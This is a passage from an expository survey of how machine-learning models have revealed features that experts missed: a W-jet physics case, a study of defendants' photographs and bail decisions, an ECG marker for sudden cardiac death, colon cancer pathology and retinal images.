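4. Add the candidate to the expert features, retrain, and see how much of the gap closes.

Suppose the expert features give an AUC of 0.70, the unrestricted model reaches 0.80, and the expert features plus the new one give 0.77. The share of the gap closed is

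$$\frac{0.77-0.70}{0.80-0.70} = 0.70$$

or 70%. The other 30% comes from something else in the data, perhaps another feature or many weak ones.

Most mistakes happen in the first step. If the expert features go into a weighted sum and the raw data go into a deep network, the gap may exist only because the network can combine known features in more complicated ways. Leaving out a feature that experts know also widens the gap and makes the candidate look more valuable than it is. Both models also need to start from the same information. A network given X-rays might beat a checklist based on blood tests without using anything that a radiologist would miss.

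### Completeness

Economists have a closely related measure. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, ask how much of the predictable variation in the data a theory captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Each $E$ is an average prediction error on new cases. $E_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a crude rule such as random guessing, $E_{\text{theory}}$ is the error of the theory after its adjustable numbers have been fitted to data, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error possible with the same features. $E_{\text{best}}$ is rarely zero, because two people with identical measurements can still behave differently, so accuracy alone is hard to judge. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that 55% accuracy would be remarkable for predicting stock prices but terrible for predicting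 the motion of the Earth.

Cumulative prospect theory predicts the guaranteed amount of money that people consider as good as a given lottery ticket. Its predictions had a mean squared error of 67.38, but by this measure it was 95% complete, so a better theory using the same features could improve very little. Much better predictions would require measuring something new. By contrast, the best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete, so it missed most of the pattern that could be predicted from features researchers already had.

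To estimate $E_{\text{best}}$, they used a lookup table that gives, for each combination of feature values, the prediction that best fits the training cases with that combination. This needs many cases per combination, so it doesn't work for photographs or blood samples, no two of which are the same. For such data, researchers have to use their best network instead. If that network predicts less accurately than is possible, the experts' features will seem more complete than they are.

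If the error in the invented example is $1-\text{AUC}$, guessing has an error of 0.5. The completeness of the expert features is then $(0.5-0.3)/(0.5-0.2)$, or 67%, and adding the new feature raises it to 90%. The share of the gap closed is calculated the same way, but with the expert model in place of the naive rule.

A theory can also score well on completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes restrictiveness as depending on how well the theory can fit made-up data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter version of completeness that takes into account all the settings that are plausible under a theory, and so penalises a theory that fits well only at a setting that happens to suit the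 data. Flexibility is also a concern when searching for new features, because someone who tries thousands of candidates will probably find one that helps a little.

### A worked case from particle physics

In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) carried out the whole comparison on simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. These collisions produce jets, narrow sprays of particles. Most jets come from a single quark or gluon, but a few come from a W boson, a heavy particle that decays into two quarks. If the W boson is moving fast enough, the two quarks' sprays merge into what looks like one jet. The task is to tell these W jets from ordinary ones.

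Physicists have designed many features, called observables, for this. The study used six. The most powerful is the mass of the jet, because W bosons have a characteristic mass. Four are ratios that compare the energies and angles of pairs and triplets of particles, and the sixth measures how much better two directions describe the jet than one does. A small neural network that combined all six had an AUC of 0.9504.

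The unrestricted model was an image network that received each jet as a 32-by-32-pixel picture, with each pixel's brightness representing the momentum deposited there. It reached 0.9531. The team computed the six expert features from the same simplified jets, so the network had no extra data to draw on. The gap was only 0.0027, but with five million jets the uncertainty was about 0.0003, too small to explain it.

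### Average decision ordering

Two classifiers can have the same AUC and make different mistakes. To compare their decisions, Faucett and his co-authors introduced average decision ordering, or ADO. It is the share of pairs, each made of one W jet and one ordinary jet, that two classifiers $f$ and $g$ rank the same way:

$$\text{ADO}(f,g) = P\big([f(x^{+})-f(x^{-})]\,[g(x^{+})-g(x^{-})] > 0\big)$$

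The product is positive when both classifiers give the higher score to the same jet, whether or not they are right. An ADO of 1 means they always agree on the order, and 0.5 means their rankings are unrelated.

Three W jets and three ordinary jets make nine pairs with one of each. Suppose two classifiers each get eight pairs right, but each misses a different one. They agree on the other seven, so their ADO is 7/9, or about 0.78, although both have an AUC of 8/9. The image network and the six expert features had an ADO of 0.971, so they disagreed on about 3% of pairs.

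### The guided search

The team looked for a seventh feature among energy flow polynomials, a large family of formulas that Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2017), in *Energy flow polynomials*, had developed to describe jets systematically. One of the simplest is

$$\sum_{a}\sum_{b} z_a z_b\,\theta_{ab}$$

where $z_a$ is the share of the jet's momentum in pixel $a$ and $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between pixels $a$ and $b$. The sum is large when the energy is spread over distant places. Other members of the family multiply more pixels and angles together, or raise them to different powers. The search covered 7,545 of them.

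Training a new classifier for each candidate would have taken far too long. Instead, the team took pairs of jets that the image network and the six expert features ranked differently, and calculated how often each candidate ranked those pairs the way the network did. The winner agreed with the network on 62% of them. It was

$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} (z_a z_b z_c z_d)^2\,(\theta_{ad}\,\theta_{ac}\,\theta_{bc}\,\theta_{ab})^{1/2}$$

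Squaring the momentum shares gives the most energetic particles extra weight. The three angles between $a$, $b$ and $c$ make a term zero unless those pixels lie in three different directions, so the feature responds to departures from the two-part shape of a W jet.

With this feature added, the expert model reached 0.9528, which closed 89% of the gap with the network. The rest is within the margin of error. But the ADO stayed at 0.971, so the seven features match the network's decisions no better than the six did. The team concluded that the network still uses some information that the seven features lack.

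The third-ranked feature was the number of particles in the jet, which physicists already used to tell quark jets from gluon jets. Adding it to the six features gives 0.9525, about the same as adding the top-ranked feature, within the error. If the original list had included it, most of the gap would have been gone before the search began.

### Searching by the true labels

Since the simulation records which jets came from W bosons, one could skip the network and look for features that correct the expert model's mistakes. The team compared the two approaches in a second experiment, starting from only the jet's mass and momentum, which gave an AUC of 0.9119. The search guided by the network reached 0.9528 after adding seven features, while the search guided by the true labels stopped improving at about 0.951.

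Some W jets look exactly like ordinary jets, so even the best possible classifier would rank some pairs wrongly. A search guided by labels keeps returning to these pairs, although no feature can correct them. If the network is close to the best possible classifier, it ranks them wrongly too. A search guided by the network therefore ignores these pairs once its features rank them as the network does, and concentrates on pairs where its features can still improve.

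*Feature Selection with Distance Correlation* (Das, Kasieczka and Shih, 2022) later showed that labels can work if the search uses them differently. Its method concentrated on jets that the current classifier was unsure about, and chose the candidate feature that most strengthened the statistical dependence between the features and the labels. On the same W jet task, it matched the image network's AUC after eight features and then passed it, without using the network. For this task, at least, people could have found good features without a deep network to guide them, although they would not have known from the six features alone how much was missing.

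### What later studies found

*Learning to Identify Electrons* (2020) later repeated the comparison for electrons, and two other studies did so for muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons. Physicists want to keep the muons that come from heavy particles such as W bosons and discard those produced inside jets. To tell them apart, they usually use isolation, the amount of energy in a circle around the muon.

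In *Learning to Isolate Muons*, Collado, Bauer and colleagues (2021) found that five energy flow polynomials closed the whole performance gap between isolation and a network in simulated data. Four simpler ones, which are easier to interpret, closed 70% of it.

In *Learning to Isolate Muons in Data*, Witkowski, Nachman and Whiteson (2023) used real collisions that the CMS experiment recorded in 2012, instead of simulated ones. Each muon's true origin is unknown in this data, so they trained the network to distinguish two mixtures, one with 98.9% wanted muons and one with 56%. The best way to do this is to distinguish the wanted muons from the others. A single new feature closed 88% of the gap. It was not among the features found in the simulation, and those did less well on the real data, even in sets of four and five. Witkowski and colleagues take this as a reason to train on real data.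 However, the simulated muons also had lower energies, and the simulation study used less of the detector, so the simulation may not be the only cause of the difference.

The method came closest to failing in *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson, 2022). Semi-visible jets are hypothetical jets in which some of the particles are dark matter and go undetected. When about 60% of the particles were invisible, the best new feature closed only 28% of the gap.

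| Task | Expert features | New features added | AUC with new features | Network | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W jets, simulated | 0.9504 | 1 | 0.9528 | 0.9531 | 89% |
| Muons, simulated | 0.807 | 4 simple | 0.842 | 0.857 | 70% |
| Muons, simulated | 0.807 | 5 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 100% |
| Muons, real | 0.848 | 1 | 0.871 | 0.874 | 88% |
| Semi-visible jets, simulated | 0.736 | 1 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 28% |

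To locate the missing information, the team removed faint particles from the semi-visible jets. The gap shrank from 0.040 to 0.021, so about half of the network's advantage depended on those particles. Simulations are least reliable for faint particles, so the network may partly have learned quirks of the software. Adding 200 more features only reduced the remaining gap to 0.010, although these jets contain an average of 60 particles. Nobody has found a short description of what the network uses there in this family of formulas.

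A small difference in AUC can also hide a large difference in error rate. Das and colleagues tried their method on jets from top quarks, where a classifier with 12 features had an AUC of 0.982 and the network LorentzNet had 0.987. But when each is set to keep 30% of the top-quark jets, the 12-feature classifier also accepts about one in 1,250 ordinary jets and LorentzNet about one in 2,200, which is a big difference in a search for rare particles.

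### Similar decisions from different features

For one kind of semi-visible jet, a model with 15 expert features had an AUC of 0.808 and the network had an AUC of 0.806, but their ADO was only 0.844, which means they ordered about one pair in six differently.

Even an ADO of 1 wouldn't prove that two models use the same features, because features that always occur together produce the same ranking. Similarly, for the W jets, the complicated winning formula and the simple particle count had almost the same effect on the classifier. Faucett and his co-authors suggest that the formula describes W jets better, while the particle count describes ordinary jets better. Either improvement moves the boundary between the two groups in much the same way.

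Das and colleagues ran their search on top-quark jets five times, and it chose the same first six features each time. The ninth feature was different in every run, but the resulting classifiers performed about equally well. The early features seem to matter for the task, while the later ones are largely interchangeable, so it would be a mistake to report any one of the later features as uniquely important.

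*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) reports that three kinds of network have "rediscovered" the standard expert features, because the parts of a jet that attribution methods mark as important are related to those features in the way theory predicts. These correlations are good evidence of overlap, but a network could show the same pattern by using something else that is correlated with an expert feature.

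### Proxy models

The fourth step of the comparison uses a proxy model, such as Goodfire's simple classifier based on DNA fragments. Proxy models can have two targets, which are easy to confuse. If a proxy learns from the true answers, its score shows whether the features predict those answers. A proxy can also learn to copy the original model's outputs, and its agreement with the original then shows how well it describes that model. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call the second approach distillation and note that the copy can be as simple as a single formula.

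A proxy can be hard to understand even when its features are readable. The model built on the seven W jet features was a neural network with three layers of 300 units, so people can read its inputs but not how it combines them. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) takes classifiers that each use one expert feature to tell quark jets from gluon jets, and replaces each classifier with a formula kept short so that people can understand it. The more informative features generally needed simpler formulas.

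A proxy should improve a model more than randomly chosen candidates do. Das and colleagues found that even random energy flow polynomials improved their classifier, though less than the selected ones did. Poor performance doesn't always mean that the inputs lack useful information. When the researchers gave a network all 7,000-plus candidates at once, it did worse than with nine well-chosen ones because its training hadn't made good use of the extra information.

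### Is the feature new?

Experts may already know about a feature that closes the gap. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a result counts as a discovery only in comparison with what scientists already know. There are three main ways to make that comparison.

The first is to control for known features, as the fourth step does. If adding the candidate to a model that already has every known feature doesn't help, it probably repeats them. The particle count in the W jet study shows how much depends on the word "every". (For chess, Schut and colleagues automated a version of this test by discarding concepts that human games could already account for.)

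Researchers can also search the literature for a model's features. Faucett and his co-authors found that only one feature with squared momentum shares had received much attention in work on jets. It ignores angles and came 5,610th in their ranking. They concluded that physicists had overlooked features that combine squared shares with angles. The novelty is modest, since the general family of formulas was already known and the team had chosen which of them to include.

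Experts can help identify a known feature that a literature search misses because its formula is different. The first feature that the guided search chose in the second experiment looked unfamiliar. After discussions with the physicist Andrew Larkoski, the team noted that for three particles its angles separate jets in much the same way as the "color ring", a feature that other physicists had already proposed. Comparing the two formulas symbol by symbol would not have revealed this similarity. Calculating the ADO between a candidate and each known feature could reveal some of these similarities, provided the known feature is on the list.

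Even a feature that passes all three tests may have several explanations. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that analyses gravitational data before the 1920s and returns Newton's formula for the energy of two bodies with an extra term:

$$V(r) = -\frac{GMm}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^3}$$

A physicist of the time could attribute the odd result to the program's preference for certain formulas, trust the model less because of it, or suspect that Newton's theory was incomplete. Einstein's theory does add a term of this form, but the physicist could not have learned that from the program's accuracy alone.

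## What have models shown experts about faces, heartbeats and tissue?

The physicists who studied jets could search thousands of ready-made formulas for the feature their experts lacked, but nobody has such a list for faces or heartbeats. Most properties of a face photograph have no formula, so a researcher has to guess the right one before testing it. Morphing removes the need to guess first. One model changes an input step by step so that another model's score rises, and people look at the result and describe what changed.

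### How morphing works

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) worked out a five-step procedure for police photographs.

1. Train a predictor $m$ that scores real inputs. Theirs estimated how likely a judge was to jail the person in a photograph.
2. Train a generator $G$ on the same kind of input. It turns a list of numbers, $z$, into a realistic picture, and a small change in $z$ makes a small change in the picture.
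3. Choose a starting $z$, work out which change to it would raise the predictor's score fastest, take a small step in that direction, and repeat this hundreds of times.
4. Show people the first and last pictures side by side and ask them what differs.
5. Have other people rate real pictures for the property that the first group named, and check whether the ratings go with the predictor's scores and with the real outcomes.

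In the third step, both models stay fixed and only $z$ changes:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,\nabla_z\, m\big(G(z_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Most combinations of pixels aren't faces, so when Ludwig and Mullainathan changed the pixels directly, the score moved as intended but the picture stopped looking like a person. With the generator, the computer can change only $z$, so every step still produces a plausible face. Their generator was a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and another, trained against it, tries to tell them from real ones.

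It is hard to tell what affects the score by comparing real people with high and low scores, because any two real faces differ in hundreds of ways, most of which have nothing to do with the score. Saliency maps didn't help either. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that estimates age, and it highlighted almost the whole face, because almost every part of a face changes with age.

Morphing can only show what the generator can draw. It also depends on people finding words for what they see. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that it therefore can't produce a concept entirely new to people.

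### A model of judges

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on how likely the person is to flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan studied 51,751 arrests from 2017 to 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23% of defendants. They trained their models on 22,696 of these cases and took most of their results from another 9,604. They set aside another 19,009 until a journal had accepted the paper, and the main findings were similar in those cases.

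The network learned from the judges' decisions, so its score reflects what sways judges. It was not trained to identify who commits crimes, and Ludwig and Mullainathan reject that interpretation as phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the head.

A model that combined the photograph with the charge, the criminal record, age and sex had an AUC of 0.780. A network that received only the photograph reached 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face accounts for

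$$\frac{0.625-0.5}{0.780-0.5} = 44.6\%$$

of the predictable signal. By another common measure, $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in decisions that a model explains, the face accounts for 0.03 out of 0.11, or 27%. The word "predictable" matters here, because an $R^2$ of 0.11 leaves most of the variation in judges' decisions unexplained. Even so, the effect is large. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest photograph scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

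Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges are making a mistake in how they respond to faces. The face may be a legitimate sign of risk, since the photograph score rises with rearrest among the defendants whom judges released. But if judges were using the face only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the score would have to come with a rise of about 1.14 in the rearrest rate, given how strongly judges respond to risk otherwise. The actual figure was 0.61. No one can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released, but the link would have to be nearly five times as strong among them to make up the difference. Police decisions about whom to arrest may also depend on appearance.

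### Ruling out what people already knew

The network might have relied only on known features such as race, sex or a trustworthy look. To check this, the team paid online workers to rate the photographs for skin tone and for four features that psychologists had already linked to how people judge faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. The team took age, sex and race from official records.

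The team also wanted to control for things that people sense but can't put into words. It showed workers pairs of defendants of the same sex and race and a similar age, paid them for correctly guessing which one the judge had jailed, and told them the answer after each guess. Anything workers could sense in a face that goes with jailing should influence their guesses, but they were right only 51.4% of the time.

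Together, these features and the guesses explained about 22% of the variation in the network's scores. The rest could have been noise, so the team also tested how well the scores, the features and the guesses each predicted the judges' actual decisions. The network's score explained 3.3% of the variation in those decisions, the known features 1.6% and the guesses 0.25%. Adding the known features and the guesses to the same regression lowered the weight of the network's score only from 0.70 to 0.62, so the score contained other information about the decisions. The guesses are a weak control, though, because guesses barely more accurate than chance can't reflect much knowledge.

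### Well-groomed and heavy-faced

The team first tried morphing with a predictor of age, a feature everyone can recognise. The researchers told participants only that the pictures in each pair differed in some hidden way. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

The team then morphed faces to change their predicted chance of jail, which rose from 13% to 41% in one example. Fifty-four people each looked at 50 pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted chance, and learned the answer after each guess. Their accuracy began close to random guessing and reached 67% after 30 pairs, so they were learning something from the pictures. When asked what it was, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person looked, using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy".

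Ludwig and Mullainathan chose not to interpret the morphed faces themselves, because researchers may see whatever idea they already have in mind. A feature that many strangers independently name is more likely to be in the pictures. To test whether the network's scores also varied with grooming, the team had 343 other people rate 32,881 real photographs for it. Defendants who looked better groomed got lower scores.

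In a second round, the team paired each jailed defendant with a released one who had similar ratings for grooming and skin tone, and trained a new predictor on these pairs. Grooming couldn't help this predictor, so the new morphs changed it little. About 22% of comments on them described a wider, rounder or puffier face, which the team called "heavy-faced". Judges were more likely to release well-groomed or heavy-faced defendants.

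| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the network's scores | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Gap in jailing rates between the top and bottom quarters | 5.5 points | 7 points |
| AUC for the judge's decision, used alone | 0.531 | 0.544 |

Each of the two new features makes a bigger difference to the jailing rate than whether the charge was violent. But together they have an AUC of only 0.553, against the network's 0.625. The known features alone reach 0.586, and adding the two new ones and the human guesses raises this to 0.601. That closes about 38% of the gap with the network, though part of the gain comes from the guesses. All the measured features together explain 27% of the variation in the network's scores. The team could have run more rounds, but stopped after two because it only wanted to demonstrate the method.

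A correlation doesn't prove that judges react to grooming. Grooming could be a sign of drug use, mental illness or poverty, but the team found little evidence of this. The team also ran an experiment in which people played the judge. They saw criminal records along with photographs that had been randomly morphed to make the faces look more or less groomed or heavy-faced. The participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions. Since the changes were random, they must have caused the difference, at least for these participants, who were not judges.

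### Did the practitioners know?

People who work in courts might have learned about these features from experience. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to jail. The staff mentioned criminal records and judges who misunderstand the law. Race was the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned. The researchers then showed them pairs of real photographs, had them guess whom the judge had jailed, and asked which aspects of the defendants' appearance mattered. A few mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

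These practitioners guessed far better than the online workers. On the 360 photographs in this test, their guesses had an $R^2$ of 0.0165 and the network's score had 0.0166. Combined, the two had an $R^2$ of 0.0338, about the sum of the separate values, whereas combining them would have added little if both had used the same features. So the practitioners were as good as the network but apparently relied on different features, which they could not fully describe. The test was small, with only 15 practitioners, all from one side of the courtroom, and judges and prosecutors might have answered differently.

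### A warning sign in heart traces

The same approach has since produced a possible medical discovery, in a study Mullainathan co-authored. Sudden cardiac death is an unexpected death from a heart problem, usually within an hour of the first symptoms. An implanted defibrillator can often prevent it by shocking the heart back into rhythm, but doctors struggle to identify who needs one. They mostly rely on an ultrasound measure called the ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the test, and many implanted defibrillators never need to deliver a shock.

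Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues looked for a better sign of sudden cardiac death risk in the electrocardiogram, or ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Obermeyer presented an early version of the work in February 2024, according to Stanford APARC's *(Machine) Learning About Sudden Cardiac Death* (2024). For *An ECG Biomarker for Sudden Cardiac Death Discovered with Deep Learning*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, the team matched more than 440,000 ten-second ECGs from about 180,000 Swedish patients with death certificates. They then trained an ordinary image-style network with 64 layers to predict who would die suddenly. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, that there was nothing interesting about the network and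 that what mattered was the data.

Unlike the photograph network, which copied judges, this one learned from what happened to the patients, so it could find something that no doctor was using.

The network had an AUC of 0.872 on Swedish ECGs that the team had held out, according to Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026). It classified 2.2% of the sample as high-risk, and 7.0% of those patients died suddenly within a year. Among the 1.9% of the sample with a low ejection fraction, the rate of sudden death was 4.6%.

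Of the patients whom the network flagged, 86.1% had no recorded low ejection fraction. Some of them may never have had it measured by ultrasound, since about 78% of ECGs in the version of the study that *Nature*'s referees read came from patients with no ejection fraction on record. A fairer comparison uses only patients whose ultrasound was normal, and the network still found a group among them with a death rate of 6.4%.

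### Tests in other countries

The network also worked on data from the United States and Taiwan, although neither test repeated the Swedish one exactly. The American test used ECGs from almost 140,000 patients (Dockrill, 2026, *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*). The network predicted recorded episodes of either of two dangerous heart rhythms that can lead to sudden death, with an AUC of 0.822. Among the 2.2% of ECGs the network rated riskiest, 29.1% were followed by such an episode within a year, compared with 3.8% overall. In Taiwan, the network had an AUC of 0.767 for distinguishing patients who later had a cardiac arrest caused by an abnormal rhythm from other hospital patients.

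In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee objected that these groups were too unlike the Swedish one and suggested moving the tests to a supplement or dropping them. Obermeyer's team replied that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect, so a model that predicts three different versions of it is more convincing. That seems a good argument that the signal is real, but a weaker one that the network would perform well in a new hospital. In the version under review, the risk threshold that flagged 1.8% of Swedish ECGs flagged 22.6% of American ones.

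The team also checked whether the network had only learned to recognise people who were very ill. They tested how well it predicted cardiac arrests that did not start with an abnormal rhythm, which a defibrillator couldn't prevent. The AUC fell to 0.585, where guessing would give 0.5.

High-risk patients who already had a defibrillator were 54.4% less likely to die suddenly than the team expected from their risk. But doctors had chosen who got the devices, so the difference may have other causes. The team calls for randomised trials.

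### The slurred downstroke

To find out what the network was responding to, the team built a generator of realistic heartbeats. According to the podcast Code & Cure, the generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each heartbeat into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it from them. The team started with a real low-risk patient's ECG and changed it step by step until the first network rated it high-risk.

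Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, such as axis deviation, a shift in the overall direction in which the electrical signal travels through the heart. But one had never appeared in the medical literature. A standard ECG records the heartbeat from 12 angles, called leads, and each beat produces a tall spike. In the lead called aVL, the line came down from the spike less sharply in the high-risk versions, which Obermeyer's team called a slurred downstroke.

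Here, the researchers inspected the morphs themselves, so the inkblot problem applies. They repeated the morphing several times and found that aVL changed most visibly each time, but that was still their own impression. The stronger check is that they turned the impression into a measurement. An ECG is a list of voltages $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$, and two simple quantities describe how sharp a stroke is:

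$$d_t = x_{t+1}-x_t, \qquad c_t = d_{t+1}-d_t$$

The first difference, $d_t$, measures how steeply the line rises or falls, and the second, $c_t$, measures how abruptly the steepness changes. A slurred stroke has smaller values of both. The team had not released the network's parameters, citing uncertainty about European privacy law, but other groups can still test the feature because anyone can calculate both differences from any ECG.

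### How much the slurring explains

One referee found it surprising that a single lead should matter so much and asked how well the network would do with aVL alone. The replies in the *Peer Review File* contain the most useful figures on this. They come from the version under review, whose full network had an AUC of 0.84. (The team later retrained it on twice as much data, which is the version that reached 0.872.)

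The simple measures of slurring had an AUC of about 0.60. Counting from 0.5, that is less than a third of what the network achieved:

$$\frac{0.60-0.5}{0.84-0.5} \approx 29\%$$

The difference is larger among the patients ranked at highest risk. Of the 1.8% of ECGs that looked most slurred in aVL, between 1.4 and 1.6% were followed by sudden death within a year. That is about three times the average rate of 0.5%, but the rate was 6.1% among the 1.8% of ECGs that the network ranked as riskiest, so most of what the network uses to predict sudden death is still unidentified.

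The choice of lead hardly mattered, since the same measures did about as well in most of the other leads and had a slightly higher AUC in some. The team also trained 12 new networks, each on one lead. Their AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, and aVL's was 0.79. So the information is spread across the whole recording, and aVL is mainly where people can see it. Obermeyer's team wrote that this challenged what they had believed. It is also a reason for caution about morphing in general, since the change people notice may not be the one that affects the model most.

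Another referee asked whether the slurring was only a new description of something cardiologists already measure, since it tends to occur with left axis deviation. The team put both into one regression, along with heart rate and the standard ECG intervals. In lead aVL, the steepness measure predicted sudden death about as strongly as axis deviation did, and each added predictive information to the other. The second measure, abruptness, was a statistically significant predictor of dangerous rhythms in that lead, but not of sudden death. The team also considered other known signs, such as a long delay before the peak of the spike, and found that they didn't match the slurring.

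The slurring is therefore probably a new but modest feature. The team replied that they highlighted it to suggest ideas about the physiology and didn't expect it to replace the network.

### Scar tissue, perhaps

Their main idea is fibrosis, thin scarring scattered through the heart muscle. Scar tissue conducts electricity poorly, so the electrical signal could break up and reach different places at slightly different times. This would blur the end of the stroke on an ECG and could start a fatal rhythm. Scattered scarring would also explain why the ECG pattern appears in so many leads.

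Magnetic resonance scans of some of the high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread fibrosis, which is consistent with the idea. But no one has confirmed it with tissue samples, and the team clearly labeled it as speculation at a referee's request. Researchers could test it without the network by comparing biopsies from patients with and without the slurring.

Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University who reviewed the study and wrote a commentary on it for *Nature*, regards the finding as new knowledge from an AI model about a test that doctors have studied for more than a century. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for cardiac arrest prevention at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, told *Scientific American* that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators. Obermeyer also wouldn't suggest implanting a defibrillator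 based on the network's score, and recommends using the score to decide who should have further tests.

### Tumour cells beside fat

Pathologists have themselves used a feature learned by a colon cancer model. In *Interpretable Survival Prediction for Colorectal Cancer Using Deep Learning* (2021), Wulczyn and colleagues trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of tumours, using 3,652 cases of stage II or III cancer. The network predicted death from the disease within five years with an AUC of about 0.70 in two other groups of patients.

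The features that pathologists already record, such as how far the tumour has spread and how abnormal its cells look, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. To explain more of it, the researchers used grouping instead of morphing. They cut the slides into small patches, had a second network sort the patches by visual similarity, and measured how much of each type every tumour contained. These amounts explained 73–80% of the variation, far more than the named features did in the mugshot study. This may be partly because the researchers could measure each type of patch without first naming it.

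The type of patch most strongly linked to high risk was easy to describe. It showed clusters of poorly differentiated tumour cells, which have lost the structure of normal tissue, next to fat. After seeing examples, people could tell these patches from others with 87–95.5% accuracy.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists could find the feature on whole slides, which is harder than recognising it in a patch that someone else has cut out. Two pathologists searched the slides of 258 Italian patients without the network and found the feature in 120. At any given time, patients with the feature were 1.55 times as likely to die as patients without it, after adjusting for the stage of the cancer. If the feature was widespread, the figure was 1.87. In 90% of cases, the pathologists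 agreed on whether it was widespread.

This is better evidence that people learned from a model than the heart study has provided so far, because the feature still predicted survival when people scored it themselves, and in a new hospital. The feature isn't completely new, since pathologists already knew that a tumour growing into the surrounding fat is a bad sign, but scoring how the tumour cells and the fat lie together was new. The study looked back at old cases from a single centre and didn't test whether the score would change anyone's treatment.

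### Sex in the retina

Sometimes a model's success is obvious and its feature is not. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists had no idea that this was possible. The result has no direct medical use, because doctors can find out a patient's sex in easier ways, but that makes it a good test case. The right answer is known, and there are no expert features for the network to have copied. (Networks can also predict race from X-rays, which is more worrying.)

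Later researchers narrowed down where the cue is. Korot and colleagues (2021) found that their network was right for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of vision, so the network probably uses something there. Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) built a network that scores small patches separately and averages the results. It did as well as an ordinary network, so the cue doesn't depend on the overall layout of the eye. Patches from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, mostly counted towards "male", and patches from the macula, the area around the fovea, mostly counted towards "female". Neither result shows what differs in those places between male and female eyes.

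Delavari and colleagues (2023) tried to answer that in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*. They looked at maps of what their own network had responded to and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female eyes differ. Then they tested each guess on photographs they hadn't used to form it. Nine of the differences were statistically significant, and five of those held up in another set of photographs. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

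Before training, 26 eye doctors did no better than chance on such photographs, and no better than people without medical training. After the researchers taught them the new features, they did significantly better. The researchers used the maps only for inspiration, so the maps' accuracy didn't matter much. They confirmed the five differences by measuring them in new eyes, but this doesn't show whether the network relies on them. One way to find out would be to alter only the vessels in a photograph and see whether the network's answer changes.

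## What have models of DNA and cells shown biologists?

People could describe a scruffy face or a slurred heartbeat because they could see it. Looking helps much less with DNA, which even a biologist sees as a long string made up of four different letters.

### DNA in the blood

When cells die, enzymes cut up their DNA, and some of the pieces, called cell-free DNA, end up in the blood. Many of these pieces carry small chemical tags, known as methylation. The pattern of tags differs between a neuron and a white blood cell, even though the two have nearly the same DNA sequence, so biologists can use it to tell what kind of cell has died.

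The length of the fragments is also informative. Inside a cell, DNA is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, which shield it from the enzymes that cut it. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 base pairs (the units of DNA length) fit around the core of a spool, and another protein holds about 20 more in place. The most common fragment in blood is therefore about 167 base pairs long. An unusual mix of lengths can mean that the DNA was packed differently or that the cells died in a different way.

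Prima Mente trained its model Pleiades on 1.9 trillion units of data, each a DNA letter or a methylation tag. The model was trained first to predict the next unit and then to reconstruct sequences, so it learned nothing about disease at this stage. According to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the company then used it to detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy.

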